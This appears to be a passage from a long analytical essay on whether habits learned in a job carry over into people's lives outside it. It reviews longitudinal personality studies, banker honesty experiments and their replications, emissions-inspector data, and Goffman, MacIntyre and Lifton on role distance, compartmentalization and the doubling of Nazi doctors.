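Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler proposed that people apply what they learn at work to the rest of their lives, an idea known as the learning-generalization hypothesis. A woman whose job requires her to use her own judgment all day might come to rely on it when she chooses a school for her children, while a man whose supervisors punish initiative might learn to wait for instructions at home too. This is a form of role spillover, although the lessons can be good.

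Kohn and Schooler had already found, in data from a single point in time, that men's job conditions were related to their psychological functioning both on and off the job. In *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility* (Kohn and Schooler, 1978), they followed men over ten years to find out which came first. They concentrated on substantive complexity, roughly how much thought and independent judgment a job requires, and used a statistical method that separates real change from measurement error. Both complexity and intellectual flexibility were highly stable over the decade.

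Even so, they concluded from data collected in 1964 and 1974 that complex work improves intellectual functioning. Schooler, Mulatu and Oates (1999), in *The continuing effects of substantively complex work on the intellectual functioning of older workers*, extended the research by 20 years with a nationally representative sample of employed men and women. They found that complex work and intellectual functioning still affected each other.

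This is some of the best evidence that work affects people beyond the job, but intellectual flexibility is an ability, which people can generally use wherever they need it. Someone who has become better at weighing evidence has no reason to stop at home, but a prosecutor who has become good at harsh questioning does, because her family would object. We therefore can't assume that harshness generalizes as readily as skill in thinking.

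Psychologists who think that jobs can change traits usually describe a gradual process. In Wille and De Fruyt's model, a job rewards certain behavior, thoughts and feelings, and repeating these for long enough may produce a lasting change in the trait. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* describes an additional step, in which repeated behavior becomes a habit and the habit generalizes across situations. The process could stop before the habit generalizes, leaving someone with a firm habit that appears only at work.

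### Do jobs deepen the traits people already have?

The most detailed evidence on which traits change comes from the Dunedin Study, which has followed children born in one New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973. *Work Experiences and Personality Development in Young Adulthood* (Roberts, Caspi and Moffitt, 2003) compared participants' answers to a personality questionnaire at 18 and at 26, and drew on interviews with 910 of them about their work at 26. About a quarter had worked more than 35 hours a week at 18, and nearly four-fifths did by 26.

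The table gives some of their results. The selection column shows how strongly a trait at 18 correlated with a feature of work at 26. The change column shows how that feature of work was related to the trait at 26, after allowing for the trait at 18. "Power" means supervising other people or having a say over their hiring, firing and pay.

| Trait | Feature of work | Selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
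| Social dominance | Power | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Hard work and ambition | Involvement in the job | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Support for traditional values | Involvement in the job | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Feeling mistreated by others | Status of the occupation | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Aggression | Power | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The traits that led people into a kind of work tended to be the ones that changed once they were doing it. Dominant 18-year-olds were somewhat more likely to have power at work at 26, and people with power had also become more dominant. Roberts and colleagues call this the corresponsive principle, and they concluded that work experiences "make us more of who we already are". They compared 98 pairs of selection and change results. In 81 pairs, either both results were statistically significant or neither was, and across all the pairs the two sets of results correlated at 0.87.

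If Roberts and colleagues are right, a job will more often make a somewhat combative lawyer more combative, and will rarely turn a gentle person into a ruthless one. The lawyer's family may find her change just as hard to live with. Gioia, who joined Ford as a critic of business, is not typical on this account. Roberts and colleagues expect people whose jobs clash with their personalities to feel alienated and try to leave, and Gioia did leave after three years.

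However, their change figures are not quite the b in the equation, because they measured work at 26, at the same time as the later traits. A woman could have become more dominant at 21 for unrelated reasons and won a promotion at 25 because of it, and the figures would look the same as if the promotion had made her more dominant.

Imperfect questionnaires could also produce part of the pattern. A score at 18 is an imperfect measure of what a person is really like, and her job at 26 may reflect something the score left out. Even if nobody's feeling of being mistreated had changed, a rough calculation from the questionnaire's reliability gives an expected change figure of about −0.09 for occupational status, around half of the −0.17 in the table. The same error would explain only about 0.03 of the 0.20 for power and dominance.

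Wille and De Fruyt's study was better timed, because it recorded people's first jobs well before it measured their personalities for the second time. Belgian students completed personality questionnaires three months before graduating in 1994 and described their jobs a year later. Researchers repeated each assessment fifteen years later. Wille and De Fruyt classified the jobs into six standard types, including "enterprising" jobs, in which people persuade or manipulate others to achieve the organization's goals or their own.

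An earlier analysis of the same graduates had found that the more extraverted ones were more likely to enter enterprising jobs (a correlation of 0.35) and the more agreeable ones were slightly less likely to (−0.16). Wille and De Fruyt expected jobs to strengthen the traits that had led people into them, and concluded that personality and work had influenced each other. Their conclusion supports the general claim that work changes people, but it doesn't show that persuading customers for 15 years makes someone less considerate to friends.

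Research on German employees suggests that people also adapt to jobs that don't suit them. *Growing Similarity*, by Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, reports on survey data from more than 11,000 employees between 2005 and 2017. The longer people stayed in an occupation, the more their traits came to resemble those of others in similar occupations. People who differed greatly from their colleagues were also more likely to leave, which could make an occupation's members more alike without anyone's personality changing. But Rossetti and colleagues report that the individuals who stayed did change.

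The corresponsive principle doesn't always predict that people will grow more like their colleagues. A shy person who stays in a sales job would become more like her colleagues if she became more outgoing. But the principle predicts that someone who was already the most outgoing person on the team will become even more outgoing, and so less like the others. Any repeated survey is also likely to show some movement toward the average, because people who give extreme answers once tend to give more ordinary answers the next time.

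### Do changes last after someone leaves the role?

Military service is useful for testing whether personality changes outlast a role, because it starts and ends at known times and most recruits then move on to quite different lives.

In *Military training and personality trait development*, Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012) followed a large sample of young German men and compared military recruits with men who did civilian service. Men who were less agreeable, less neurotic and less open to experience at school were more likely to enter the military, so the groups differed before training began. After training, the recruits were also less agreeable, which Jackson described as how considerate and friendly someone is with others, than the comparison group, and this difference was still present five years later. Jackson told Time that the differences continued after the men had gone to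 college or taken civilian jobs.

This finding comes closer than most to showing that a role can change how someone behaves outside it. The men were no longer taking orders or living in barracks, so they had little reason to keep up a military manner. But the researchers did not randomly assign men to military service. The recruits were less agreeable to begin with, and they may have differed from the others in ways the questionnaires missed, such as already planning to enter tougher occupations.

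Most of the recruits' other traits changed in much the same way as those of men who had not served. Without this comparison group, researchers would have attributed those changes to the army. According to The Psychologist, the maturing that people often credit to military training may be an effect of young adulthood.

*Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, a German study of draftees, reports that personality and life satisfaction remained "remarkably stable" despite large changes in the men's surroundings and daily routines. This is compatible with the lasting difference in agreeableness if military service affects only one trait, or only some men, but the two results make it doubtful that service generally transforms people. The difference in agreeableness is plausible but needs to be confirmed.

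### How large are the effects?

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that the average effects are real but small. Krauss and Orth (2022) combined 30 samples totaling 53,112 people to study self-esteem and work, including job satisfaction, income and stress. The effects of work on later self-esteem ranged from 0.02 to 0.05. Selection, the effect of self-esteem on later work, was generally stronger, ranging from 0.05 to 0.10. An effect of 0.05 would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

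Two more recent meta-analyses cover the Big Five traits. One combined 11 long-term studies of income, with about 134,500 participants followed for four to nineteen years. CUHK Business School's *Your paycheque may change your personality, and vice versa* reports that people tended to become more conscientious and emotionally stable after their incomes rose, and that people who became more conscientious and stable went on to earn more. Higher income also led to lower agreeableness and extraversion.

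The other combined 11 studies of job satisfaction, with 142,914 participants, and added a German study that surveyed more than 2,000 employees 11 times. According to the University of Mainz, where one of the researchers works, job satisfaction and the same two traits, conscientiousness and emotional stability, affected each other over time. The strength of the effects varied with the sample, the kind of work and the time between measurements.

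The drop in agreeableness matters most to the worry about roles, because agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to kindness. But income is a crude description of a job. A surgeon and a property developer may earn the same amount, and we can't tell from their incomes whether either has to mislead people. The fall in extraversion is also hard to reconcile with the Dunedin finding that people with power at work became more dominant, although dominance is only part of extraversion and power is not the same as pay. Wendong Li, who led the income study, suggests that a raise encourages people to stick to methods that already work and to explore less, but the study did not demonstrate this.

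Such disagreements are common in research on personality change. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events* compares four reviews and meta-analyses of how events such as starting a job affect traits. Each found some effects, but their findings overlapped little.

A small effect can grow if a job continues to influence someone. Suppose b is 0.05 and a is 0.7 over a period of several years, and a woman's work is always one standard deviation above average in the relevant respect. After one period, her trait is 0.05 standard deviations higher than it would otherwise have been. After two, it is 0.085 higher, because she keeps 70 percent of the earlier change and adds another 0.05. The total approaches b / (1 − a), or about 0.17, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 57th. If these figures are typical, a lifetime in a job could change someone more than a single study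 suggests, but it probably wouldn't transform their personality.

That calculation also assumes that b really measures change within a person. In many studies it may not.

### Stable differences that look like change

The two equations are called a cross-lagged model because each variable predicts the other at a later time. The model can yield an estimated effect of work on personality even when no job has changed anyone's personality.

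Suppose that confident people generally have better jobs because of their upbringing, and that neither their underlying confidence nor the underlying quality of their jobs ever changes. People's questionnaire scores still vary a little, since they have good and bad weeks, and their jobs go through good and bad spells. Suppose also that:

- confidence scores at two times correlate at 0.65;
- job quality at two times correlates at 0.5;
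- confidence and job quality correlate at 0.2, whether researchers measure them at the same time or years apart.

The standard formula for a regression with two predictors then gives

b = 0.2 × (1 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.07

d = 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.10

A single confidence score is an imperfect guide to someone's usual confidence, and the quality of her job supplies some of the missing information. A cross-lagged model would therefore show a small effect of jobs on confidence and a slightly larger effect of confidence on jobs, even if neither influenced the other. These spurious effects are about as large as many that researchers report, so a small b from such a model is weak evidence that work changes people.

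Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each person with her own average. They can test whether a woman is more confident than usual after having a better job than usual. This requires at least three measurements, because two can't separate her usual level from a temporary rise or fall. *Transactions between Big-5 personality traits and job characteristics across 20 years* (Holman and Hughes, 2021) used three rounds of data to study how traits, workload and freedom at work affect one another. The income meta-analysis also required at least three measurements and examined changes within individuals, which makes its findings more persuasive than those of a two-round study.

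Comparing people with their earlier selves still doesn't rule out other causes that change over time. A man who recovers from depression may become more emotionally stable and also get a better job. Researchers who don't know about the depression may conclude that the job made him more stable.

### What the questionnaires leave out

Most of these studies asked people to describe themselves in general, and those descriptions may partly reflect how they behave at work. A new manager's dominance score can therefore rise even if she is no more domineering with her husband than before. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and recommend using several sources. To test for role spillover, the most useful additional source would be people who know the participant only outside work.

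Dropout can also bias the results. The Dunedin Study lost unusually few people, assessing 96 percent of its surviving members at age 26, but Wille and De Fruyt could include only 266 of the 934 students who had originally enrolled. Those 266 had started out slightly more extraverted and open to experience than the rest, but otherwise had similar traits. This suggests that the missing graduates were not very different in 1994, but it doesn't show how they changed afterward. If people whose work had made them bitter were less likely to return a questionnaire, the study would underestimate the harm that jobs can do.

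The most important gap in these studies is that they measure personality but seldom moral conduct outside work. The questionnaire results don't show whether a manager lies to his wife or a recruit later treats his neighbors badly. A conscientious employee may work hard to defraud pensioners, and a person can become less agreeable by getting better at refusing unreasonable requests.

The Dunedin aggression scale comes fairly close to measuring a moral trait, because people with high scores hurt others for their own advantage and are willing to frighten them. Participants who had gained power over other employees had not become noticeably more aggressive, which counts a little against the idea that authority generally makes people ruthless. But they were 26, and the most common jobs among them were sales assistant or representative, secretary, bartender, primary school teacher and clerk. An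 effect that occurred only among debt collectors or trial lawyers would not show up in the average.

Even a study of those occupations could miss spillover that appears only in response to specific cues. An investigator who has become suspicious only of vague stories about lost property can truthfully answer on a questionnaire that he trusts most people.

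## Do people act differently when they are reminded of their job?

If a disposition operates only when the cues of a role are present, reminding someone of the role should change her behavior at once, even at home. Moving to a workplace with different customs should change it too. On this view, being at work is one of the situations in a person's if-then signature, and thinking about work may be enough to trigger the response. Economists have tested reminders on bank employees and changes of workplace on vehicle inspectors. These studies measured how honestly people acted, whereas most research on personality and work relies on how people describe themselves.

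### Bankers tossing coins

In 2014 the economists Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal published an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank. They randomly assigned the employees to two versions of a questionnaire. According to a University of Zurich summary, one version had questions about their work, including how long they had been in banking, and the other had questions about their leisure. The versions differed in only seven questions. For example, the work version had a question about the employee's function at the bank in place of one about hours spent watching television (Villeval 2014).

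Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private, so nobody could check the results they reported online. They knew before each toss whether heads or tails would win. Each win was worth about $20, so an employee could claim up to $200. *Honesty in Regional Cooperative Banks* (Maurer, 2019) explains that employees could be paid only if they reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen person from a pilot study. The researchers then drew lots to decide which of those employees to pay.

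The University of Chicago Magazine reports that the 67 employees who had answered questions about leisure claimed to win 51.6 percent of their tosses, which is close enough to 50 percent to be luck. The 61 who had answered questions about their job claimed to win 58.2 percent. If the reminder made no difference, a gap this large would occur about three times in a hundred.

As in Thielmann's coin-toss task, the researchers could only compare each group's reports with what honest people would report on average. Suppose that the members of a group report all their real wins and also claim a share c of their losses as wins. Their reported rate will be

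0.5 + 0.5c

For the employees reminded of their job, 0.5 + 0.5c = 0.582, so c, the share of losing tosses they reported as wins, is about 0.16, or roughly one in six. They claimed about 355 wins in 610 tosses, 50 more than we would expect from honest people. For the other group, c is only about 0.03.

This calculation doesn't show how many people lied. If every liar claimed all ten wins, about 16 percent of the reminded employees lied. If every liar misreported only half of his losses, about 33 percent did.

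Cohn and his colleagues ran a very similar experiment with 133 employees from other industries, and reminding them of their jobs did not make them less honest. Collins points out in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* that they reported 3 percentage points fewer wins after the reminder. But they were not especially honest overall. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) report in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* that these employees claimed to win 57.8 percent of their tosses across both versions of the questionnaire, almost the same as the bankers who were reminded of their jobs. The bankers who had been thinking about their leisure were the unusual group, because they hardly cheated at all.

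This looks like good evidence of containment. If banking had made these employees dishonest in general, those who answered questions about leisure should have cheated too. However, the experiment had no neutral version. The leisure questions reminded bankers of life outside work, which may have made some of them more honest than usual. The leisure group was also so small that its members could have misreported up to about a tenth of their losses and the researchers couldn't have told this apart from luck.

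### Attempts to repeat the result

Psychologists call a reminder of this kind priming. In her dissertation, *Dishonesty*, Rahwan (2022) notes that priming was one of the first targets of criticism when researchers began failing to reproduce well-known results. A large project to repeat prominent social science experiments left out the banker study because bankers are hard to recruit.

Rahwan and her colleagues recruited 620 employees of a bank in the Asia Pacific region and 148 of a bank in the Middle East. They also tested people outside banking, including financial regulators. The regulators' winnings went to charity because their employers did not want staff to profit from lying. The table shows the percentage of tosses each group claimed to have won.

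| Participants | Without job reminder | With job reminder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 128 bankers | 51.6 | 58.2 | 6.6 |
| Asia Pacific, 620 bankers | 53.0 | 54.0 | 1.0 |
| Middle East, 148 bankers | 54.9 | 56.9 | 2.0 |
| Asia Pacific, 242 people in other jobs | 54.8 | 58.5 | 3.7 |
| Middle East, 67 regulators | 51.1 | 50.3 | −0.8 |
| Europe, 205 regulators | 52.6 | 52.2 | −0.4 |

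Only the difference in the original study was statistically significant. The largest difference in the new samples was among people who did not work in banks, which is hard to explain if banking has a special effect.

The reminder seems to have worked in the Asia Pacific bank. After the coin tosses, employees completed word fragments, and those who had answered questions about their job produced more banking words, such as "credit". The same check failed in the Middle East, perhaps because the fragments were unsuitable. Rahwan and colleagues had expected "_ _ o c k" to suggest "stock" to bankers, but of the 71 who received the reminder, 47 wrote "clock" and only two wrote "stock".

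Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let researchers in, so the new study's participants differed from theirs. They also said that the procedure and the kind of bank differed, and argued that the new study could not settle whether their result applied to other institutions or countries. The recruitment figures support their first point. Rahwan's team approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*.

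The differences in procedure are a less persuasive explanation. The top prize was about $140 rather than $200, but that is still a lot for a ten-minute survey. Rahwan and colleagues also told bankers they were studying norms and attitudes among professionals, whereas the original participants thought the study was about life and satisfaction. This might have put the bankers on their guard, but in a separate experiment with 925 online workers, cheating did not differ significantly between these two ways of presenting a study's purpose. About 30 percent of the Asia Pacific bankers said they knew of research like this, but the reminder had no significant effect even among those who didn't.

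The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the original data are compatible with a true effect between almost zero and about 13 percentage points. For Rahwan's two banks together, the range is about −1 to 4 points. An effect of 2 or 3 points would fit both. If reminders do make bankers less honest, the average effect is probably much smaller than the first study's estimate, although it could be larger in some banks.

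Maurer used the same design in four regional cooperative banks in Germany and also found no evidence that employees were less honest after a reminder of their job. The sample was small, and Maurer discloses that he sits on the supervisory board of one of the banks. He had expected these banks to be different because they do no investment banking, many of their customers are also their owners, and rural employees meet customers socially, which could give them a reason to be honest at work. If so, containment may be weaker in small towns, and this may benefit the bank's customers.

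### What else a reminder might bring to mind

Even if the original effect was real, the bank's customs might not explain it. Marek Vranka and Petr Houdek, whose criticism Maurer reports, suggested that questions about a bank make people think of money. Mejia and Skorburg cite a 2013 study in which people prompted to think about money were more likely to see a choice as a business decision, and then behaved less ethically. But thoughts of banking don't seem to be enough on their own, because they did not make people outside banking dishonest, according to Big Think's *File this one under “well, duh.”*

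Vranka and Houdek also proposed that bankers may live up to their bad reputation. Cohn's team asked 183 men at a municipal office to predict how various groups would report their coin tosses, and the men expected bankers to report about as many wins as prison inmates. Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* describes an earlier study in which Maréchal and colleagues found that prisoners were more likely to cheat at coin tossing after being reminded of their criminal past. Both groups might have been acting on what outsiders think of them rather than on anything they had learned in a bank or in prison.

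In *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, Stöckl (2015) offers another interpretation, based on the payment rule. An employee had to match a rival's total to have any chance of a prize. Against an honest rival, reporting three wins would succeed only 17 percent of the time, while reporting seven would succeed 95 percent of the time. Bankers reminded of their work may have treated this as a problem of risk and return, the kind they solve in their jobs. The role would still be affecting conduct outside it, but through a habit of calculating payoffs rather than a habit of lying.

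Reminders can also improve conduct. Mejia and Skorburg cite studies in which people were more likely to behave ethically after thinking of themselves as moral. If so, a bank employee may have several sets of habits, and an experiment that brings out one of them is weak evidence of which one he usually follows outside the experiment.

### What a reminder can't show about character

Three bankers could all report coin tosses honestly after questions about leisure but lie after questions about their job, each for a different reason. The first was honest when he joined the bank and learned to lie there. The second already had the habit of lying at work from a job at a car dealership. The third has no such habit, but he follows whatever standard he has just been thinking about, and would lie as readily after questions about his poker club. Banking changed only the first, but we couldn't tell that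 from their reported tosses.

The absence of an effect is just as ambiguous. If a job made people dishonest everywhere, both groups would claim more false wins, and the reminder might make no difference. But the reminder would also make no difference if people had always been dishonest, or if neither the job nor the reminder affected them. In the Asia Pacific bank, both groups claimed more wins than honest people would. Local people in other jobs did too, so we have little reason to blame the bank.

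Nobody had tested these employees before they joined the bank, but we can compare new employees with experienced ones to look for signs that the work had changed them. In the original study, people with more years of professional experience did not report more wins. This is slight evidence against the idea that banking gradually makes people dishonest, but the sample was small, and the most dishonest or most honest employees might have left.

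Former bankers could provide better evidence, because they have left the role. Rahwan and colleagues found that the reminder had a statistically significant effect on the 38 former bankers in their Asia Pacific sample. They suggest that people might carry a bank's norms into later careers, but warn that the group is too small for firm conclusions. With only 16 people in one condition and 22 in the other, a few people's lucky coin tosses could have produced the result.

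### Inspectors who changed garages

Reminders last a few minutes, but a new employer can influence someone every working day. In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) examined what happens when vehicle emissions inspectors work at more than one garage. "Spillovers" in the title refers to the influence of firms on employees, not to role spillover.

Inspectors are supposed to fail cars that pollute too much, but customers tend to return to garages that pass their cars. To pass a dirty car, a dishonest inspector can temporarily adjust the engine or test a cleaner car in its place. Pierce and Snyder had records of more than three million tests from 2003 and 2004 in a northern US state. As with the coin tosses, they couldn't observe individual lies, so they looked for suspicious pass rates. Some garages passed more cars than others even after Pierce and Snyder allowed for the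 cars' model, age and mileage, and the differences were too large to be chance.

They then focused on 1,104 inspectors who had worked at two or more garages. They estimated how lenient each garage was from the tests other inspectors did there, and compared each inspector's pass rates at different garages. This kept them from mistaking selection, such as lenient inspectors choosing lenient garages, for the garage's influence.

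Inspectors' pass rates shifted toward those of the garage where they were working. When an inspector went to a garage with a pass rate 10 percentage points higher, his own pass rate for similar cars rose by about 1.8 points, for example from 90 percent to nearly 92 percent. The garage's influence was more than three times as strong at large garages as at small ones, and much weaker for inspectors who did the most tests.

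An increase of 1.8 points leaves most of the gap between the garages unexplained. Pierce and Snyder take this as a sign that people bring their own lasting ethical standards to a job. That is plausible, though some of the gap may reflect error in measuring how lenient each garage was, since many had only one or two inspectors. We also can't tell whether an inspector had his standards since childhood, for example, or acquired them at his first garage.

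Inspectors also adjusted quickly. Pierce and Snyder found no significant difference between the new garage's influence in the first month and its influence later, whereas it should have been weaker at first if inspectors lost their old garage's habits slowly. They conclude that organizations were mainly influencing how inspectors behaved, not fundamentally changing what they believed was right. Mejia and Skorburg cite the study as evidence that people adapt to their colleagues, which it supports. But it fits less well with their hypothesis that organizations gradually reshape character, because a disposition that had become part of the inspector should not have changed so quickly under a new employer.

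Pierce and Snyder caution that they can't be certain what caused the change, because nobody assigned inspectors to garages at random. An inspector with new debts might move to a lenient garage and also become more willing to take a bribe. They also can't separate the influence of coworkers from that of pay or the owner's rules. A garage that rewarded inspectors for every car they passed could make them lenient just as quickly, even if they disapproved of leniency throughout.

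On containment, the study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that some of an inspector's behavior at one garage doesn't carry over when he moves to another, even though he is doing the same job. The records cover only vehicle tests, so they can't show whether years at a lenient garage also made him more willing to cheat on his taxes.

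## How do people keep what they do in a role apart from the rest of their lives?

People keep a role separate from the rest of their lives in several ways, not always knowingly. They can show that they don't take the role entirely seriously, which the sociologist Erving Goffman called role distance. They can follow different standards in different parts of life and never compare them, which the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre called compartmentalization. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that Nazi doctors had gone further and formed a second self for their work in Auschwitz, a process he called doubling. Any of these might keep people from behaving at home as they do at work. But they can also make it easier to go on harming people at work, which troubled MacIntyre and Lifton.

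### Role distance

In his 1961 essay "Role Distance", Goffman used the term for behavior that conveys "some disdainful detachment" from a role while the person performs it. His example was people riding a merry-go-round. Three- and four-year-olds ride with complete seriousness. Slightly older children want onlookers to see that they are more than merry-go-round riders, so they lean back or let go of the post. Parents riding beside a small child look as if they are there only to watch the child. They all still perform the role, since they stay on until the ride is over.

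Goffman also found role distance in operating rooms. In a conversation that The New York Review of Books reproduces, a nurse warns the chief surgeon that they are running out of sutures, and an intern suggests finishing with Scotch tape. The joke lets the intern show that he is more than the most junior doctor in the room. Goffman thought chief surgeons joked for another reason. They made light of small mistakes to keep the team calm, because a surgeon who insisted on his rank might make a nervous assistant clumsier. In that case, role distance helps people do the job well.

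Role distance might also protect a person's character. *Role distance, role identification, and amoral role behavior* (1970) observes that role theorists had mostly tried to explain why people conform and had neglected how people avoid being completely absorbed by a role. A trial lawyer who laughs over lunch about how fierce she was that morning evidently regards the fierceness as a performance. She may be less likely to be fierce at home than a colleague who thinks of himself as a fierce person.

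The joke doesn't help the witness, however. A debt collector who rolls his eyes while reading out a threatening script frightens the debtor just as much as an enthusiastic collector would. If rolling his eyes lets him keep thinking of himself as decent, he may stay in the job longer. His detachment doesn't reduce his responsibility either, because it suggests that he already sees what is wrong with the script and can hardly claim he never thought about it.

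### Compartmentalization

People who compartmentalize may have no such awareness. MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, imagines a railway official, J, who had learned that a good person carries out his assigned duties and doesn't meddle in what isn't his concern. J was a father and the treasurer of his sports club, and at work he scheduled trains. Early in his career he was mildly curious about what the trains carried, but his superiors firmly told him to attend only to his role. He got into the habit of not noticing, and kept it even when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews bound for extermination camps. When people questioned him later, he said sincerely that he had not known, that it was not for someone in his position to know, and that he had done his duty.

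MacIntyre thinks something similar is common in modern societies. In the 1970s he took part in a study of the American electric power industry. Executives gave somewhat different answers to essentially the same questions depending on whether they were answering as executives, parents or concerned citizens, and they seemed unaware of this. They could not seriously consider reducing overall power consumption as executives, but they could as consumers or citizens.

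In a compartmentalized society, each area of life has its own norms about which considerations are relevant. Having different duties at work and at home is not enough, since every society has different roles. People often meet one another in only one area, and they have nowhere to examine the norms together from outside. MacIntyre gives the example of a company scientist who moves between different standards of honesty, often without realizing it. She may not deceive her chief executive, but she must keep quiet when he exaggerates her team's progress to support the share price. If she falsified data in a journal, other scientists would expel her from their community. At a party, she can lie freely to escape a bore.

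Other people help to keep the standards apart. MacIntyre suggests that if someone at a policy meeting of the power executives had proposed reducing consumption, the others might have treated the proposal as a joke or ignored it. If he had persisted, they would have stopped treating him as a participant. Gioia got a mild version of this response when his colleagues at Ford wondered why he had brought up the Pinto.

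MacIntyre considers compartmentalization a defect of character, though someone who worries only about role spillover might welcome it because it keeps the habits of work at work. He thinks that people with integrity have become unable to be one kind of person in one setting and quite another elsewhere. On this view, even if J was a loving father throughout the war, that would not show that his job had left his character intact.

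Integrity as MacIntyre describes it is close to a global trait, which situationists think few people have, but he doesn't expect people to develop it alone. They need families, workplaces, schools or local communities in which others regularly question their judgments. His position is therefore closer to Merritt's than it first appears, since both think good character depends on other people. Merritt looks to those people for support, and MacIntyre also wants them to challenge a person's judgments.

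### Why J is to blame

MacIntyre accepts that J did not know what his trains carried, but still considers him guilty. He argues that people are responsible for what they intend and for features and effects of their actions that they should have known about. A role sometimes excuses ignorance. An examiner should award the prize to the candidate with the highest marks without considering how arrogant he is. But a clerk in a lost property office shouldn't return a handgun to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid, even though his job is to return property. Adults have to tell such cases apart, which sometimes requires them to question the standards of the role, something J never did.

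MacIntyre thinks people can be blamed for this even if their society has left them unable to question its standards, because they help to divide themselves. Moving smoothly from one role to another is a skill that doesn't belong to any of the roles. Even a ticket seller has to decide whether to do the job carefully or carelessly, and that decision leads to further questions, such as whether to keep doing the job this way. It takes self-discipline to stop thinking at that point. MacIntyre therefore describes the missing thoughts as refusals, and the divided person as a "co-author" of the division. He considers J even more responsible than people in a compartmentalized society, because J could say what his way of life was and proudly judged it to be the best.

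This argument works only if the awkward questions come up. They did for J, who was curious about his trains and gave up his curiosity. They may not have for Gioia, if he is right that the routines of the recall office kept the Pinto reports from standing out. In that case, he had no questions to ignore. We could still blame him for not looking harder, and MacIntyre does advise people always to ask what their society needs them not to know. But that is a lesser fault than refusing to consider a question that has already come up.

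Some people may also be less divided than MacIntyre supposes. Sinnicks argues in a doctoral thesis that MacIntyre overstates how far people accept the dominant definitions of success, and so underestimates how well the communities he values can survive the threat from modern corporations. If Sinnicks is right, more employees have a place where they can compare the standards they live by, and fewer can use the lack of one as an excuse.

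### Doubling

J avoided learning what his work involved, but the doctors at Auschwitz could not. They decided which arriving prisoners would go to the gas chambers, a procedure known as selection. Lifton (1986), in *The Nazi Doctors*, proposes that they managed this through doubling, which he defines as "the division of the self into two functioning wholes". He calls the new one the Auschwitz self and the old one the prior self. Lifton gives doubling five features:

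- The two selves are partly independent but connected. A doctor needed the Auschwitz self to function in the camp, and the prior self to go on seeing himself as a humane physician, husband and father.
- The Auschwitz self is a whole self, able to deal with the entire environment of the camp.
- The doctor experiences it as a means of psychological survival in a place dominated by death.
- It helps him avoid guilt, because the second self does the "dirty work".
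- It forms largely outside his awareness, and it involves a significant change in his moral consciousness.

Lifton distinguishes doubling from the older psychoanalytic idea of splitting, which resembles what the French psychologist Pierre Janet called dissociation. In splitting, part of the self stops responding to its surroundings or is at odds with the rest. Lifton thinks this could explain a doctor's lack of feeling about the killing, but not a year or two of routine participation, which draws on the whole person.

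Doubling also differs from multiple personality, in which the selves tend to be unaware of each other or to regard each other as alien. Lifton writes that the Auschwitz doctor knew he selected prisoners but did not interpret selections as murder. The doctor's prior self appeared only at odd moments and with family and friends outside the camp.

The doctors doubled to different degrees. Lifton describes one he calls Ernst B., who avoided taking part in selections but came to sympathize with some of the most extreme Nazi ideas. Josef Mengele befriended children in the camp and then drove some of them to the gas chamber himself. The chief doctor, Eduard Wirths, remained in conflict and eventually killed himself.

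Lifton thinks doubling can save a soldier's life in combat, and that Auschwitz inmates also had to undergo a form of it to survive. In the doctors, it protected their view of themselves and made it easier to continue the killing. The camp encouraged this doubling, and Lifton calls Auschwitz an "atrocity-producing situation", meaning one so organized that an average person who enters it will commit atrocities or become associated with them. He sounds like a situationist here, but he holds that the doctors remained responsible even though much of the process took place outside their awareness, and that doubling was likely to mean a choice for evil.

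After the war, some of these men seemed to leave the role behind. Lifton reports that even doctors who had taken a direct part in murder could resume practice in their home areas and become conscientious, much-admired physicians. Kurt Heissmeyer had infected twenty Jewish children with tuberculosis at the Neuengamme camp and then asked for them to be murdered so that they could not be witnesses. He went home to Magdeburg and became a highly regarded lung specialist. His later patients may have been safe with him, but we can infer very little about his character from that. The separation was not complete in everyone, since Ernst B. still felt nostalgic for the sense of purpose people had had in the Nazi era.

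### Did the doctors really have a second self?

The evidence for doubling comes largely from interviews that Lifton conducted more than thirty years after the war. *Medicalized Killing in Auschwitz* (Lifton, 1982) reports interviews with 28 former Nazi doctors, only five of whom had worked in concentration camps. He also interviewed about 80 Auschwitz survivors, many of whom had worked there as prisoner doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' review of *The Nazi Doctors*. The historian Geoffrey Cocks doubted that this evidence was enough to support conclusions about German doctors, let alone humanity in general, as Haw reports in *Reception of Nazi Doctors by Robert J. Lifton*.

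The doctors also had a motive to describe themselves as divided. Lifton recognized that many of them met him because they wanted another doctor to confirm that they were healers. A man who wants this will naturally treat his time in the camp as foreign to his real self. Survivors could describe how a doctor behaved at the time, but they couldn't observe whether he had a second self. We therefore can't tell from the interviews whether he formed one in 1943 or began to describe himself that way later.

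It is also unclear what would count as evidence against doubling. Lifton believed that every Nazi doctor in Auschwitz doubled, even Mengele, who adapted so easily that Lifton wondered whether he needed to double at all. Lifton concluded that he did, partly because Mengele was both friendly to children and willing to kill them. But a person with a fragmented character could be both without forming a second self. The medical historian Charles Roland objected, in a review that Haw summarizes, that people can do terrible things without dissociating from their original selves.

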